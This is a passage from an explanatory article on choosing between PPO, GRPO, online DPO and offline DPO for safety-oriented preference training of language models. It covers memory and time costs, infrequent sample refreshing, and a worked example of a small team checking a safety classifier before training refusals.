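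GRPO can also use fewer models. With a KL coefficient of zero, it loads no reference policy, according to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*. Zero is the default there and in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*. If a simple rule also scores the responses, GRPO loads only the policy. Both choices are risky in safety training. A simple rule will miss many phishing templates, and without a KL penalty the policy can move freely towards responses that the scorer overrates.

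In addition to its weights, a model in training needs memory for its gradients and for the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. A common set-up with the Adam optimiser adds about 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for each 8-billion-parameter model in training.

| Method | Models | Weights (GB) | Weights and training state (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | 64 | 288 |
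| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward | 48 | 160 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | Policy, reward | 32 | 144 |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 32 | 144 |
| DPO with precomputed reference probabilities | Policy | 16 | 128 |

PPO needs far more memory than the other methods because it trains two models, the policy and the value model. Removing the reference policy from DPO reduces its total by only 11 per cent. These totals exclude the intermediate results that a model stores during each update, which take more memory as batch size and response length increase.

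Small teams can avoid most of the training state with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small sets of added ones. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO would take 220 GB of memory in their set-up, while PPO with LoRA took 68 GB. Switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference policy, so the two can share one copy of the original weights. The paper's method, Hydra-PPO, gets all four of PPO's models from one base model in this way. It gave better answers than ordinary LoRA training with the Llama model, but worse ones with a smaller model.

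DPO can share a base model in the same way. With LoRA, PPO therefore doesn't have to use much more memory than DPO. The larger difference is in time.

### Writing and scoring responses

*ReaL* (2024) lists six operations in one round of PPO. The policy generates responses, the reward, value and reference models each process them, and training then updates the policy and the value model. Offline DPO only needs to update the policy, and to run the reference model if its probabilities aren't already stored.

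Generating responses is the slowest part of on-policy training. A model can process a finished 500-token response in one pass, but it needs about 500 passes to generate one, because each token depends on those before it. Processors are also underused when some responses finish before the longest one. *RLHFSpec* (2025), citing earlier measurements, puts generation at more than 68.4 per cent of the running time, so eliminating every other operation would save less than a third of it. GRPO removes the value model, which saves a lot of memory but can't save much time, and sampling a whole group of responses for each prompt may cancel out the time saved.

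Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can require generating as many responses as GRPO. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, GRPO generates 80,000 responses in one pass over the prompts. Online DPO generates the same number if it picks the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt.

Offline DPO generates no responses during training, but someone has to produce its data first. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) examines the resources that the American research institute Ai2 used to develop Olmo 3. Generation took most of the time and energy in the reinforcement learning stage. But generating synthetic data for SFT and DPO, and filtering prompts for reinforcement learning, also took about 4.9 million GPU hours. However, developers can reuse stored data in many training runs, including data that others produced.

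### Why is it cheaper to refresh samples at intervals?

Refreshing the sampling model less often can save time even when the policy generates just as many responses. Each refresh copies the latest weights from the training software to separate generation software. To switch between the two quickly, the system often keeps the training state in memory during generation, which leaves less room for generating many responses at once. With longer intervals between refreshes, the system can clear that memory and generate a large batch. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the work is also easy to split between machines, since every response in the batch comes from the same frozen model.

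Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, measured how much time GRPO saves by refreshing its samples less often. They tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each run made 4,096 updates and used the same number of responses. Standard GRPO refreshed its samples every 4 updates, or 1,024 times. The modified version, μ-GRPO, refreshed them every 1,024 updates, or four times. On average, μ-GRPO made generation 1.82 times as fast and the whole run 1.53 times as fast.

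Ordinary GRPO trained poorly on such old samples, so it had to be modified. With four refreshes, its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell by 4 to 9 points on every model. As the policy moved away from the one that had generated the samples, the clip blocked more and more of the updates. Loosening the clip helped at first, but then training collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring responses. Suppose the policy has learned not to begin an answer with "Sure, here is the email". GRPO still lowers the probability of the later words in old responses with that opening, although the policy would now almost never reach them. These updates change the policy's weights without correcting anything it is likely to write. μ-GRPO loosens the clip and skips a low-scoring response once any of its tokens has become extremely unlikely.

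With these changes, average accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy fell by 2 points, although training time also fell the most, from 58.2 to 25.9 hours. Differences this small are uncertain, because the researchers used the same benchmarks to choose the best version from each run and to report its accuracy. Refreshing the samples sometimes during training still seemed to help, as accuracy in a test on one model was 48.0 per cent with four batches of samples and 45.7 per cent with one.

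All these tests used mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. Chat training may need more frequent refreshes, as it did in the semi-online DPO experiments.

### The case for fixed data

Developers can inspect a fixed dataset before training. They can remove pairs in which both responses are refusals, correct labels and look for shortcuts the model could learn. Fixed data also make it easier to find the cause of a problem afterwards. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's open training data and code to trace a loss of safety to individual preference examples, then tested targeted changes to the data. Developers can also log the samples from an on-policy run, but they can't read them all before training begins because the policy generates them during training.

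Fixed data also make runs easier to repeat. Two on-policy runs with different random seeds soon train on different responses. The generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which Hugging Face warns can make training unstable. Offline DPO avoids both problems, but its results can still vary between runs, as they did in the study of Arabic safety training.

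The practical case for offline training is strongest when each attempt is slow or expensive, as with agents that search the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tried GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter research agent. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They then trained an agent offline, with SFT on 33,000 recorded attempts and DPO on 21,000 pairs. The SFT model generated the attempts in these pairs, and another language model scored them.

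DPO improved the offline agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, though most of the agent's improvement came from the earlier SFT stage. The finished agent beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks and lost to it on the other three. Offline training can therefore be competitive, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two agents also learned from different data.

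Zhou and colleagues list the search fees for offline training as zero, but their figure excludes the cost of making the data. Their tasks took an average of 11.2 tool calls. If the 33,000 recorded attempts averaged the same number, and every call was a search at their assumed price of $1 per 1,000, the search fees would have been about $370. That is close to the price of the GRPO trial, but they paid it only once and released the data for others to use. The study didn't test safety.

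*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) defends offline training on more theoretical grounds. It argues that much of the evidence against offline learning is really evidence against DPO and similar losses, so a better loss might narrow the gap. It adds that many supporters of online learning still recommend online versions of DPO, so improving such losses would help with both approaches. Offline training is also simpler, which matters for prototypes and small budgets.

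Their own example of a flaw in DPO concerns prompts that the model already handles well. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer one harmless answer to another, and the reference policy already gives the two answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's best policy gives the more popular answer 98.9 per cent of the time. One version of their method, EXPO, instead minimises

$$\Big(u_\theta-\big[\lambda\,u_{\text{ref}}+(1-\lambda)\,u^*\big]\Big)^2$$

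where $u_\theta$ is the first answer's share of the probability that the policy gives to the pair, $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the same share under the reference policy, and $u^*$ is the share of labellers who prefer that answer. In the example $u_{\text{ref}}$ and $u^*$ are both 0.6, so the policy stays where it is. This is useful for keeping ordinary answers varied. For a phishing request, though, developers usually want the near-certainty that DPO produces.

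With Llama-3-8B, EXPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7 per cent for DPO. However, Hu and colleagues compared EXPO only with other offline methods, so it is unclear whether a better loss can make up for the lack of fresh samples.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a less compute-intensive compromise that keeps the stored pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is likely to write. This reduces the mismatch without any sampling, but can't add responses that the dataset lacks. It could also give too little weight to refusals that the model rarely writes but may most need to learn.

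### Using DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence

Developers can combine methods. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 trained its models with DPO and then with reinforcement learning using automatically checkable rewards. Ai2 used PPO for the reinforcement learning stage of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. It switched to GRPO for the later 32-billion-parameter model, which removed the need for a reward model.

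Olmo 3 also went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in both its instruction-following and reasoning versions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the chosen responses made the reasoning model worse on every test, while DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones improved it. Reinforcement learning then gave better overall results when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. Offline pairs can evidently prepare a model for on-policy training, at least for general abilities.

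Any of the three stages in this sequence could include safety data, so we can't tell from it which stage taught Olmo 3 to refuse harmful requests. Goodfire traced a loss of safety to the preference data, which suggests that those data matter. Ai2 is unusually open about its training, so its methods may not be typical of other developers.

Many research agents also combine offline and online training. Of the eight other systems that Zhou and colleagues list, six used both, one used only offline training and one only online. "Offline" can mean SFT alone, so the list doesn't show how many used DPO.

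### A worked choice for a small team

Suppose a small team wants an 8-billion-parameter chat model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. The team has 500 harmful prompts, a classifier that scores responses for safety, and a few people who can label responses. It samples eight responses to each prompt. The classifier rates all eight responses as safe for 300 prompts, some as safe and some as harmful for 150, and all eight as harmful for 50.

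Before relying on those counts, the team checks the classifier. People label a few hundred responses, including some that start as refusals and then supply what the user asked for, without seeing the classifier's scores. Suppose they find 100 harmful responses, two of which the classifier wrongly passed as safe. At that error rate, if errors are independent, the classifier will pass at least one response in 15 per cent of groups of eight that are entirely harmful. Training would then reinforce a harmful answer as the best in its group. With an error rate of 10 per cent, this would happen in 57 per cent of such groups.

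Because the estimate is based on only 100 harmful responses, the true error rate could also be as high as about 7 per cent. The team should therefore label more responses if it can. When the classifier passes only one answer in eight, someone should read that answer to check that it is safe.

The choice then depends on both checks.

| Result of the checks | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier often passes harmful responses | Offline DPO on pairs that people have checked | People can correct fixed labels before training, while fresh samples would keep exposing the model to the classifier's errors |
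| The classifier is reliable, but most prompts draw only harmful responses | Offline DPO on stored pairs that include a refusal, then another round of sampling | Sampling can't reinforce refusals that the model doesn't write |
| The classifier is reliable, and many prompts draw both kinds of response | DPO with samples refreshed at intervals | The pairs match the model's current mistakes, and people can inspect each batch |
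| The same, but refreshed DPO has stopped improving the model | GRPO | It learns from all eight responses instead of two, and can use differences between graded scores |

This team should start with refreshed DPO, using the 150 prompts that draw both kinds of response. It should leave out pairs in which both responses are refusals, because training on them can make refusals less common. For the 50 prompts that draw only harmful responses, it can add stored pairs in which both responses come from other models. Pairing another model's refusal with the model's own answer would risk teaching the model to recognise which model wrote a response. The team should also include harmless prompts, such as the office manager's question about phishing emails, and use helpful answers as the chosen responses.

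GRPO isn't the first choice because it had no clear advantage over DPO trained on fresh samples in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and it needs a system that can switch constantly between generation and training. It can also be slow on modest hardware. Hugging Face's introductory example, which trains a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics, takes about a day on eight GPUs. If the team moves to GRPO, it can see how much of its sampling is wasted, because Hugging Face's software reports the share of samples from groups with equal rewards.

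After each round, the team samples responses again to both harmful and harmless prompts. If the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones, changing the training method will achieve little, so the team should look for new attacks that work and repeat the checks on those.
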